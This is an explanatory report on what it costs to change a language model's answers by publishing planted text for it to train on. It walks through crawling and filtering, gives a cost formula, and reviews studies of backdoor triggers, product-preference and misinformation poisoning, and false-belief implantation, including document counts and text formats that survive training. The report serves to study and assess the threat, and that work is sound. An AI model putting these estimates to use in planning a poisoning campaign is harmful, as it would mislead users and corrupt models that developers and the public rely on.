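# What it costs to change a language model's answer by publishing text for it to train on

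## How a web page reaches a model's answer, and what has to be paid for

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which words come next. It learns to do this from a huge collection of text, its training corpus, much of which comes from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can in principle add to the corpus, and someone who publishes enough about a product or a politician may change what later models answer on that subject. Security researchers call hostile attempts to do this "data poisoning". A more neutral term is "planted text", meaning text that somebody publishes to change what a model says. A "planted document" is a single item of planted text, whether a long article or a two-line comment.

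Planted text can be true. A manufacturer that floods the web with accurate praise for its own printer relies on the same mechanism as a government that spreads an invented history. Both also pay for everything they publish, though much of it may never reach a model.

### The path of a page

The path begins when someone puts text on a web page. They may own the page, or it may belong to someone else who lets outsiders write on it, as many blogs do through comments.

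Next, a crawler has to find the page. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page it visits; one round of this is called a crawl. AI developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a large new crawl about every month, and run their own crawlers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period from about March 2013 to May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl and the company's own ClaudeBot. These crawlers do not access pages behind a password or a paywall. Both companies also say that their crawlers follow robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit, so they should not collect a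 planted document from a site that blocks training crawlers.

Even if a crawler saves a page immediately, months can pass before a model trained on it is released. GPT-6 Astra went on the European market on 3 September 2026, about three months after its web collection ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September and gives June as the model's knowledge cutoff.

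The crawler saves a page's code, in which the article sits among menus, footers and advertising. An extraction program then tries to keep the main text and discard the rest. This step alone can make a campaign fail. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that the wording of automatically placed web advertisements never appears in the copies Common Crawl stores, because a browser fetches the advertisement only after the page has loaded. Buying such advertisements therefore adds no training text.

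Then come the filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, describe the usual order: after extraction, developers identify the language of each document, apply rules of thumb about its form (length, repetition, odd symbols) and remove near-duplicates. Many add a quality filter in the form of a small trained model that scores each page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), an account of a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes much the same sequence. (A token is the unit in which models read text, about three quarters of an English word.)

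Filtering and duplicate removal can discard most of the pages in a crawl. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from 184.9 billion documents that Common Crawl had saved over twelve years. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion. A blocklist of web addresses, a set of rules and a quality model cut that to 23.2 billion, before further rounds of duplicate removal and selection. Most of the documents lost up to that point were therefore exact copies, and about 56% of the distinct ones remained. Removing exact copies is the step that matters most to anyone who plants text, because it reduces a thousand identical pages to one.

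A page that survives all these steps may still be dropped or repeated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents every stage of an openly released model's development, describes repeating web pages according to their quality score. In its example, the lowest-scoring 40% of the material is dropped and the top 5% is included seven times.

The finished corpus goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If a printer's name often appears shortly before the word "reliable", the model comes to give "reliable" a higher probability after that name. The model keeps no dependable record of which pages caused this change or who wrote them.

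Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, developers tune it on sample conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They choose this material themselves and can check it far more closely than they can check the web. Post-training can weaken the effect of planted text, so an effect that researchers measure in the base model may be smaller in the chatbot people use.

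### Training and live search

A page can also reach an answer without training, through live search. The chatbot looks up web pages when the user asks a question and writes its reply from what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic use separate programs to collect training text and to support search. OpenAI's GPTBot collects possible training text, OAI-SearchBot supplies ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User opens particular pages in response to a user's request. A site's owner can admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot, but if the owner allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot for training and two other programs for search and user requests. Since 30 October 2026, it has also recognized a general signal that websites can use to refuse AI training.

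A page found through live search can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as the search system picks it up, but it has to rank among the results for each search, and it stops working when it disappears. Text in the training corpus takes months to have any effect. After that, it can influence answers even when the chatbot doesn't search, and deleting the page doesn't change a model already trained on it. The costs below are mainly for the training route.

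### Backdoors and influence without a trigger

Much of the well-known evidence on planted text concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger phrase, which the attacker chose and keeps secret, so other users see a normal model.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) covers both kinds of influence. Three of its four attacks needed a trigger, which is a secret phrase in the prompt. One of these made the model produce gibberish, and another made it repeat private instructions. The fourth, called belief manipulation, needed no trigger. It aimed to make a model prefer one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers, for any user who asked for a comparison. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) makes the same distinction and studies untriggered influence, using false documents that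 affect any response on their topic. Advertisers and propagandists need untriggered influence because the people they want to reach will never type the secret phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor. This is the best-known number in the field, but it does not carry over directly to ordinary claims. A backdoor's trigger is usually a string that hardly occurs anywhere else, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to react to it differently. But if someone plants the claim that a printer is reliable, the corpus may also contain hundreds of reviews by people whose printer jammed.

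### Dose and competing evidence

Those reviews are competing evidence, meaning text already in the corpus that supports a different answer. The dose is the amount of planted text in the final corpus. Researchers state it as a number of documents or as a share of all tokens, and the two measures can make the same campaign look very different.

In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a dose of 0.1% of training tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic both report text corpora of more than 10 trillion tokens, so the same dose would require at least 10 billion tokens, or 20 million documents of 500 tokens each. A thousand documents of that length would total 500,000 tokens, at most one in every 20 million. The cost of a campaign rises with the size of the corpus if changing an answer takes a fixed share of the text, but not if it takes a fixed number of documents.

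Neither way of counting accounts for competing evidence. Suppose twenty web pages discuss a kettle that came on sale last month. A thousand planted documents would make up 98% of the corpus's documents about it. The same number of planted documents about the boiling point of water would be far outnumbered by the textbooks and encyclopedia entries that contradict them.

### The cost formula

The bill for a campaign follows from one line of arithmetic:

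total cost = fixed costs + (N / p) × c

N is the number of planted documents that the final corpus must contain for the answer to change. The inclusion rate, p, is the probability that one published or attempted item ends up in that corpus, and c is the cost of one attempt. Fixed costs are those the campaign pays once regardless of its size, such as software or website setup. Getting N documents into the corpus takes N / p attempts, the same calculation that Graf and colleagues use.

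In a hypothetical campaign, N is 1,000, p is 10% and each attempt costs one cent. The campaign needs 10,000 attempts, which cost $100 on top of its fixed costs. If p falls to 0.1% while the text and the price per attempt stay the same, it needs a million attempts, which cost $10,000.

| Inclusion rate (p) | Attempts needed | Cost of the attempts | Cost per included document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | $100 | $0.10 |
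| 1% | 100,000 | $1,000 | $1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

The last column, c divided by p, is the most useful figure for comparing places to publish, because a cheap comment that almost never survives may cost more in the end than a more expensive page that usually does.

An inclusion rate of 0.1% is plausible. Graf and colleagues estimate 0.13% for comments on other people's websites. They multiply the chances that a page accepts comments, that crawling and extraction preserve the comment, and that the filters keep it. If three stages each let through one item in ten, only one in a thousand would remain.

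p and c have to be measured over the same unit, either pages tried or comments posted. The 0.13% figure counts every page a commenting program might try, but only 3.4% of the pages in the paper's sample had comments, so the program could post nothing on most of them. Counting only posted comments raises p to about 4%, some thirty times higher. The total cost stays the same if c also rises to include the cost of finding a page that accepts comments. An estimate that combines the higher p with the lower c will be far too low.

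The formula gives an average, and it works best when each document is included or excluded independently, which is often not the case. If all the planted pages are on one website and a developer blocklists that site, all of them are excluded together. An inclusion rate of 10% could then mean a one in ten chance that every page gets in, rather than a certainty that a tenth of them do. The rate p is also specific to one developer's corpus, because other companies use different crawlers and filters.

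### How uncertain each term is

The plausible values for each of the three terms span several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Estimates of N span almost five orders of magnitude, from the 250 documents of the backdoor result to the 20 million worked out above for a dose of 0.1% in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Part of this range reflects real differences between subjects, since competing evidence varies so much, but it also reflects ignorance. Researchers can rarely afford to pretrain a model of commercial size just to test planted text, so they extrapolate from small ones. Their estimates depend, too, on what they count as a changed answer. Zhang and colleagues counted belief manipulation as successful when a model gave the favoured statement a higher probability than its mirror image. A campaign that needs the chatbot to recommend the product in its own words may need more text.

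Estimates of p range from roughly 0.1% to nearly 100%. Developers' choices account for some of this range. At a single stage of their pipeline, Li and colleagues kept 34.2 billion documents, where the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion. The form of the text also matters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues ran machine-generated pages through public filtering pipelines and found survival rates from under a fifth to over nine tenths, with much of the difference due to a minor formatting detail. Besides survival in the filters, p also depends on whether the crawler saved the page in the first place. The leading companies do not publish their filters in any detail, so outsiders estimate p from open pipelines and hope that the commercial ones behave similarly.

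The cost of an attempt, c, probably varies by a factor of 100,000 or more. A short machine-written comment can cost a small fraction of a cent, while a sponsored article on an established news site can cost hundreds of dollars.

c and p tend to rise together, because the places that cost more to publish in are often those that crawlers visit and filters keep. The overall uncertainty is therefore smaller than the factor of ten trillion we get by multiplying these ranges together, which would make any estimate worthless. Suppose that a comment costs a tenth of a cent and gets in 0.1% of the time, while an article costs $200 and gets in half the time. The prices differ by a factor of 200,000, but the cost per included document is $1 for the comment and $400 for the article. The range for N is not narrowed by any similar link.

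## How much text a model must see before its answer changes

Much of the range for N depends on whether changing an answer takes a fixed number of planted documents or a fixed share of the corpus. Even a 0.001% share of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 200,000 documents of 500 tokens each. That is 800 times the 250 documents in the backdoor result, and would cost 800 times as much at the same cost per included document.

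### The case for a fixed number

To distinguish between these two possibilities, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts and the usual measure of a model's size. Bigger models generally got more text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus. Each planted document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt.

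An attack counted as successful if it raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect did not weaken even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. If success had depended on the share, the largest model would have needed over 5,000 documents.

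Their smaller experiments gave the same result. A model of 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and its success depended on how many planted samples it had seen, even though their share of the text varied from 0.1% to 5%. The same held in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

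The evidence that triggered behaviour takes a fixed number of documents is strong, although a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is almost 40 times as large as the biggest one in the study. Souly and colleagues leave open whether other behaviours need more data and whether the effect survives realistic post-training. People who cite the result often omit those limits. Graf and colleagues, for instance, use a threshold of about 250 documents to estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to try, but their own training experiments concern brand preferences and involve no trigger.

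### Why an opinion may need more than a trigger

Pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose that a certain kind of context appears k times with the planted continuation and m times with a competing one. A perfect predictor would give the planted continuation a probability of

k / (k + m)

For a secret trigger, m is zero. The fraction equals 1 whether the rest of the corpus has a billion tokens or ten trillion, so the only open question is how many examples the model needs to pick up the pattern, which Souly and colleagues measured. For an ordinary claim, m is the competing evidence, which tends to grow as a developer collects more of the web. If m doubles, the campaign needs twice as many planted documents to keep the fraction the same. On this reasoning, the effect depends on the planted share of the text about the subject, and the size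 of the whole corpus matters only insofar as it adds more of that text.

Clean text can even strengthen a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model, told to answer only in German, had written the lists in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without the name, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not. They explain that the planted lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list, and that the clean lists supply the contrast. The planted share was far higher than anyone could reach on the open web, so the experiment can't be used to estimate N. But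 it does give a reason not to apply a count measured for triggers to opinions, because clean text can strengthen the link between a trigger and a behaviour, whereas competing evidence counts directly against a planted claim.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, came close to directly testing how the proportion of false text affects a model's answers. They took models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that had finished pretraining and trained them further on passages about 52 well-established facts, varying the proportion that gave a false answer and using no trigger. The models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the passages were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least 90% were. The rate was well below 50% when half the passages were false, most likely because the models had seen the true answers many times in pretraining as well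 as in the new passages.

A model's answer may also change unevenly as it trains on more text. Churina and colleagues saw a model's preference stay the same for long stretches of training and then flip within a short span. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports similarly abrupt changes in ordinary factual learning, with thresholds in both the proportion of the corpus that contains the facts and the size of the model. If planted claims behave the same way, a campaign that stops just short of the threshold could cost almost as much as a successful one and have very little effect.

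Share is the natural unit for at least one outcome, which is general damage to the model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training text was corrupt, and compared them on clean text. The loss of quality, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the corrupt share ε:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both vary with model size and training length. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^a. A vandal might want to damage the model, but a printer company wants it to work well and recommend its printers.

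### Experiments without a trigger

The early reference point is a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues. They prepared 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For products they picked the favoured brand at random, and for facts they always planted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each comparison, they used 40 questions in the planted text and kept 10 for testing. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were planted. After instruction tuning and preference training, the models still favoured the planted answer more often than models trained without the planted text, for both products and facts.

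That 0.1% dose worked, but the minimum may be far lower. Zhang and colleagues tested lower doses only for the gibberish trigger, which survived post-training at 0.001%. The 100 comparisons also appear to have shared the 0.1%, since the paper describes only seven poisoning settings, too few for a separate run on each comparison. If so, each comparison got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, and someone promoting a single product might need much less text than the 0.1% figure suggests.

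The smallest test in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used a million tokens. It replaced 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The paper's supplement describes models of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters and a test in which the model continued short openings about a vaccine's safety, risks or side effects. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot instead reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose, and that later instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

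An increase of 4.8% is small. The 2,000 articles made the model somewhat more likely to produce harmful text across a broad subject, but they did not make it give one chosen reply to one question, which is usually what an advertiser or a propagandist wants. Alber and colleagues also assumed that the number of articles needed grows in proportion to the training text. They estimated that the equivalent attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as much text, would take 40,000 articles. If a fixed number is enough, it would still take 2,000.

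Graf and colleagues varied both the dose of planted text and the size of the training corpus. For each of three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote short question-and-answer texts favouring one side, planted 40 of them and held back 20 for testing. They trained models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, at planted doses of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted texts scored a little over 50%.

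In the base model of 1.3 billion parameters, the three doses raised the score by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 points. The first tenfold increase in text added 7.5 points and the next added 0.3. At 0.1%, models of every size gained between 18.6 and 20.7 points, so something other than dose seems to limit the gain to about 20 points. Repetition is one possible explanation. If each of the 40 texts was about 50 tokens long, they totalled only 2,000 tokens, and each would have appeared about 260 times at the lowest dose and 26,000 times at the highest. Further copies of the same sentence probably teach a model little. A real developer would also remove most exact copies before training.

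Larger models trained on more text, so the same number of planted tokens made up a smaller share of their corpora. The table pairs runs with similar amounts of planted text but a tenfold difference in share. The token counts are based on 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Planted tokens | Share of corpus | Model size (parameters) | Gain in base model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65 million | 9.5 |
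| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709 million | 11.1 |
| 600,000 | 0.01% | 150 million | 16.0 |
| 520,000 | 0.001% | 1.3 billion | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65 million | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709 million | 17.6 |

The gain seems to depend more on the number of planted tokens than on their share of the training data. With about 270,000 planted tokens, the gain was no smaller when the share was ten times lower. With 520,000 to 600,000, it was almost five points smaller at the lower share, which is far less than a tenfold drop. The last two rows are close to the ceiling, so we can conclude little from them. At a constant share of 0.001%, the gain grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, as the number of planted tokens grew from 26,000 to 520,000.

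This comparison, like Souly and colleagues' main experiment, has the weakness that corpus size and model size rise together. A larger model may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. This may not matter much for estimating the cost, since commercial models are larger too. But the biggest corpus here held 52 billion tokens, about 1/200 the size of a commercial one. The planted questions were also narrow. Ordinary web pages seldom state whether Citroën beats Renault on rough roads, so the training data probably contained little direct competing evidence, even though both companies are famous.

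### What instruction tuning leaves

Graf and colleagues went on to tune each model on sample conversations that contained no planted text, and most of the effect disappeared.

| Planted dose, 1.3-billion-parameter model | Gain in base model (points) | Gain after instruction tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

A hundred times more planted text raised the tuned model's result by 0.3 of a point. With only three brand pairs and 20 test questions for each, that difference is too small to mean anything, and all three results can fairly be called the same. Larger models also lost a larger share of their gain. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its gain, while the two largest models kept under 15%.

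If that trend continued, a commercial model would keep almost none of the bias. However, Zhang and colleagues found a bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Lighter post-training can't explain why it survived, because their models also went through preference training, which Graf and colleagues left out. A larger dose can't explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues planted only about a million tokens per comparison, if the comparisons shared the budget, while Graf and colleagues' largest run used 52 million for a single brand pair. Both teams used 40 questions per comparison and scored models by comparing the probabilities of two answers.

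The format of the planted text is a better candidate. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs as chats, in the layouts of five existing assistants, so that it would resemble the conversations the finished model would handle. Graf and colleagues used simpler labels for the two speakers and, in separate runs, a plain question-and-answer format and one with no labels. At 1.3 billion parameters and the 0.1% dose, the labelled formats kept gains of 2.6 and 2.2 points after tuning. The unlabelled text ended 0.3 points below the clean model, although it had moved the base model by 18.2 points. Part of the drop after tuning may come from the test itself, because the researchers tested each base model in the format of its own planted text but each tuned model in a new chat layout. A preference learned in one format may be hard to elicit in another.

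This would be bad news for most campaigns, because the articles and comments people normally publish look more like the unlabelled text than like a chatbot transcript. The evidence for it is weak, though, since the formats differ by only two or three points at that size. Another possible cause is the tuning data. Graf and colleagues used conversations from the collection built for the open model Olmo 3, and Zhang and colleagues used two older sets. Neither team planted the same text and then varied the tuning, which would test this explanation. Studies of triggers don't show which result is more likely to hold, since Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a triggered effect that survived post-training and grew stronger with model size, the reverse of what happened to Graf and colleagues' brand preferences.

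Preference training may bring a further loss, at least for products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and pick a favourite. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most common name. For running shoes, models usually name Nike but recommend Brooks. To find when this difference appears, Parikh measured the probability that three open models would choose the usual pick over the usual name after each stage of training. Instruction tuning changed that probability by at most 6 points, in either direction. Preference training then raised it by 11, 16 and 24 points in the three models.

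The preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 preference pairs for one of the models, looking for requests for a recommendation, and found three in which the better-rated answer named the brand that models tend to pick. Another model's preference data came from ratings by a single judge model, and its picks moved towards the brands that a later version of that judge recommends. So a developer can unintentionally change which products a chatbot recommends, without using any text about those products. Parikh also found that preference training tended to favour brands that were less obvious choices for the base model. A campaign that makes a printer the first one a model names could therefore still end with the chatbot recommending a rival. Parikh did not study planted text, but the effect that Graf and colleagues found had mostly disappeared before any preference training,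 which could weaken it further.

### Repeating a claim and acting on it

The figures so far count an answer as changed when a model gives the planted version a higher probability, or when its output contains more false text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu tested whether a changed answer also changes what the model does. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and trained matched control models on the true versions. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the planted capital 95.8–100% of the time.

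The same models then answered questions in a guessing game. A player following a fixed rule had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using the model's replies to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the capital was among four named cities, and the game never mentioned the false statements. If the model consistently applied what it had learned, the player would nearly always pick the planted city, but that city's share of picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. One model with 8 billion parameters chose the planted answer 99.4% of the time when asked directly, but led the player to the planted city in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% for its control.

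The false training still made the player find the true capital less often with all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false replies often pointed to a third city. A campaign that wanted people to choose its product would have spent part of its money causing confusion, some of which would benefit its competitors.

A second experiment used real posts that falsely reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages based on the posts, within a small corpus of 256,000 tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings, the kind of open-ended writing that people ask chatbots for. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of its 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of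 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that did not mention arson. Some answers repeated the story of arrests without the false number, so a general story may be easier to plant than an exact figure.

Both experiments trained finished models on concentrated text. In pretraining, that text would be mixed with other text and followed by post-training, so the 1,000 statements and 100 passages can't be used as estimates of N for pretraining. The results do mean that it may cost far less to make a model repeat a claim than to make it act on the claim.

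### From doses to documents

The next table converts the pretraining doses into documents of 500 tokens. The third column is for the case where a commercial model needs the same number of planted tokens. The last column is for the case where planted tokens must make up the same share of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

| Experiment | Planted tokens | Documents if the count carries over | Documents if the share carries over |
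|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, trigger | 420,000 | 840 | 32,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% | 520,000 | 1,040 | 200,000 |
| Alber and colleagues, 0.001% | 1 million | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01% | 5.2 million | 10,400 | 2 million |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters, 0.1% | 52 million | 104,000 | 20 million |
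| Zhang and colleagues, 0.1%, all 100 comparisons | 100 million | 200,000 | 20 million |

The 840 documents in the top row contain the same text as the well-known 250, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. Graf and colleagues' lowest dose is only slightly larger in tokens, but it sounds like an attack on a different scale because it is usually given as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues probably used a million tokens per comparison, which would put a single claim at 2,000 documents by count or 200,000 by share of the training data.

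The count is the better guess for a subject that few other pages discuss, because a larger corpus then adds little competing evidence. For a subject discussed across the web, the share is the safer guess, though it may still be too low if the web largely agrees on a different answer. At a hypothetical $1 per included document, Graf and colleagues' lowest dose would cost about $1,000 by count and $200,000 by share, and their highest would cost $104,000 by count and $20 million by share. After instruction tuning, both doses moved the model by roughly the same amount, two or three points.

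## How the amount grows from new products to well-known facts

Most subjects have more competing evidence than a kettle mentioned on twenty pages and less than the boiling point of water. To estimate how many planted documents (N) these subjects require, we need a rule for how N grows with the competing evidence. Three rules each fit some of the experiments, but their estimates for a well-known fact differ by a factor of thousands.

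### Three rules and three cases

The simplest rule is a flat threshold, with the same N for every claim. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted followed this rule. They used 840 documents of 500 tokens each, which we can round up to 1,000 documents.

Under proportional growth, the planted documents have to outweigh the documents against them. Suppose that M documents support a different answer and s documents already support the planted one. Rearranging the earlier fraction, k / (k + m), shows that a campaign that wants its answer to have probability p needs

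N = r × M − s, where r = p / (1 − p)

The ratio r is 1 for an even chance, 3 for a probability of 75% and 9 for 90%.

The third rule depends on how plausible the claim is, given everything else the model has learned. A model that has read about kitchens and physics will find "this kettle is reliable" more likely than "this kettle boils water without power", even if nobody has written about the kettle. We can express the starting point as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the planted answer's probability divided by its rival's. Zero means that the two are equally likely, and a large negative number means that the planted answer looks absurd. If the log-odds start at L, the campaign wants them to reach T, and each planted document adds an average of b, then

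N = (T − L) / b

The table applies the rules to invented page counts, with a target probability of 75%. In the last column, the model's starting preference is assumed to match those counts, and a claim with no supporting pages is treated as having one.

| Case | Pages for and against | Flat threshold | Proportional growth | Log-odds to make up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle launched last month | 0 and 20 | 1,000 | 60 | 4.1 |
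| One of two established brands | 5,000 and 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Textbook fact | 0 and 1 million | 1,000 | 3 million | 14.9 |

The proportional figure for the kettle is lower than any pretraining experiment supports, since 100 documents failed even for a trigger with no competing evidence. A reasonable estimate is the flat threshold or the proportional figure, whichever is higher. With these numbers, competing evidence starts to raise the number of documents needed at about 330 opposing pages.

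For the two brands, the number of documents needed depends heavily on the target probability. If the web is evenly divided between them, one extra document is enough in theory to make the model favor one brand, but raising that brand's probability to 90% takes 40,000 documents.

The rules differ most on the textbook fact. Under proportional growth, changing the answer takes 50,000 times as much planted text as it does for the kettle. Under the plausibility formula, it takes less than four times as much, because a logarithm grows so slowly. That formula assumes that nothing counteracts the planted text. If true documents keep arriving during training, each one partly reverses the effect of the planted ones, and the amount needed should be close to the proportional estimate.

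### Facts that the web mentions rarely or often

Some facts appear in ten documents on the web and others in a hundred thousand. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used this variation in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* to study how much text a model needs to learn a fact. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around 10 such documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

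That is roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents, with no sign of a fixed threshold, though an average over many questions would hide sudden jumps on individual facts. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare facts were not simply harder. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many documents and barely changed where there had been few.

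These counts overstate how many documents state the fact. The researchers read 300 of the matched documents and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so 10,000 documents may include about 3,300 useful ones. A planted document that states its claim outright could have as much effect as several ordinary pages.

The paper also helps estimate M. Its trivia questions mostly concerned facts that appeared between 100 and 100,000 times in an 825-gigabyte corpus. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens is roughly fifty times as large, so a textbook fact could realistically appear in a million documents. The ranking of facts by document count was very similar across corpora, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the web collections. Counts from a public corpus should therefore give a fair idea of which subjects have the most competing evidence in a private one.

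*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) took the causal test further by returning a model to an earlier point in its pretraining, editing the relevant documents in the next stretch of text and training it again. The results support the link between such documents and what a model knows, but the usual ways of finding relevant documents do not fully explain it, so any count of competing evidence is approximate. Neither study planted false answers, so they are better evidence of the minimum needed to learn a fact than of the ratio needed to overturn one.

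### False facts in finished models

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to overturn facts by fine-tuning a finished chat model with 70 billion parameters on machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated a false claim as true. Each document had about 500 tokens, and the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from invented news to subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and blatant ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

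They compared 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The model typically began to answer in line with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents it did so reliably for the more plausible claims, while adding more documents still increased the effect for the blatantly false ones.

This is the best direct evidence for the plausibility rule. The probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests. Blatantly false claims also needed more varied text. For one of them, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones cut the success rate from 80% to 50%, with the same total amount of training. Even a successful change could be inconsistent. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to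 solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Fine-tuning mostly lacks the competition between true and planted documents that the proportional rule describes. The model had learned the true version earlier, but little or nothing in the new text repeated it. In pretraining, documents supporting each version are mixed together until the end. The range of 2,000 to 10,000 is therefore probably too low for a fact that many documents support, and it may be too high for a new subject, where a model has no settled answer to unlearn. The fine-tuning also came after the model's post-training, so no later stage could weaken the effect.

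A November 2026 experiment measured something different from what the curve shows, although it seems to extend the curve to smaller numbers. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on documents about 40 false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in a special tag. They then put 80 other false facts in the tag and counted how often the model used them as if they were its own knowledge.

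| Documents per training fact | Answers that used a new fact as the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 32% |

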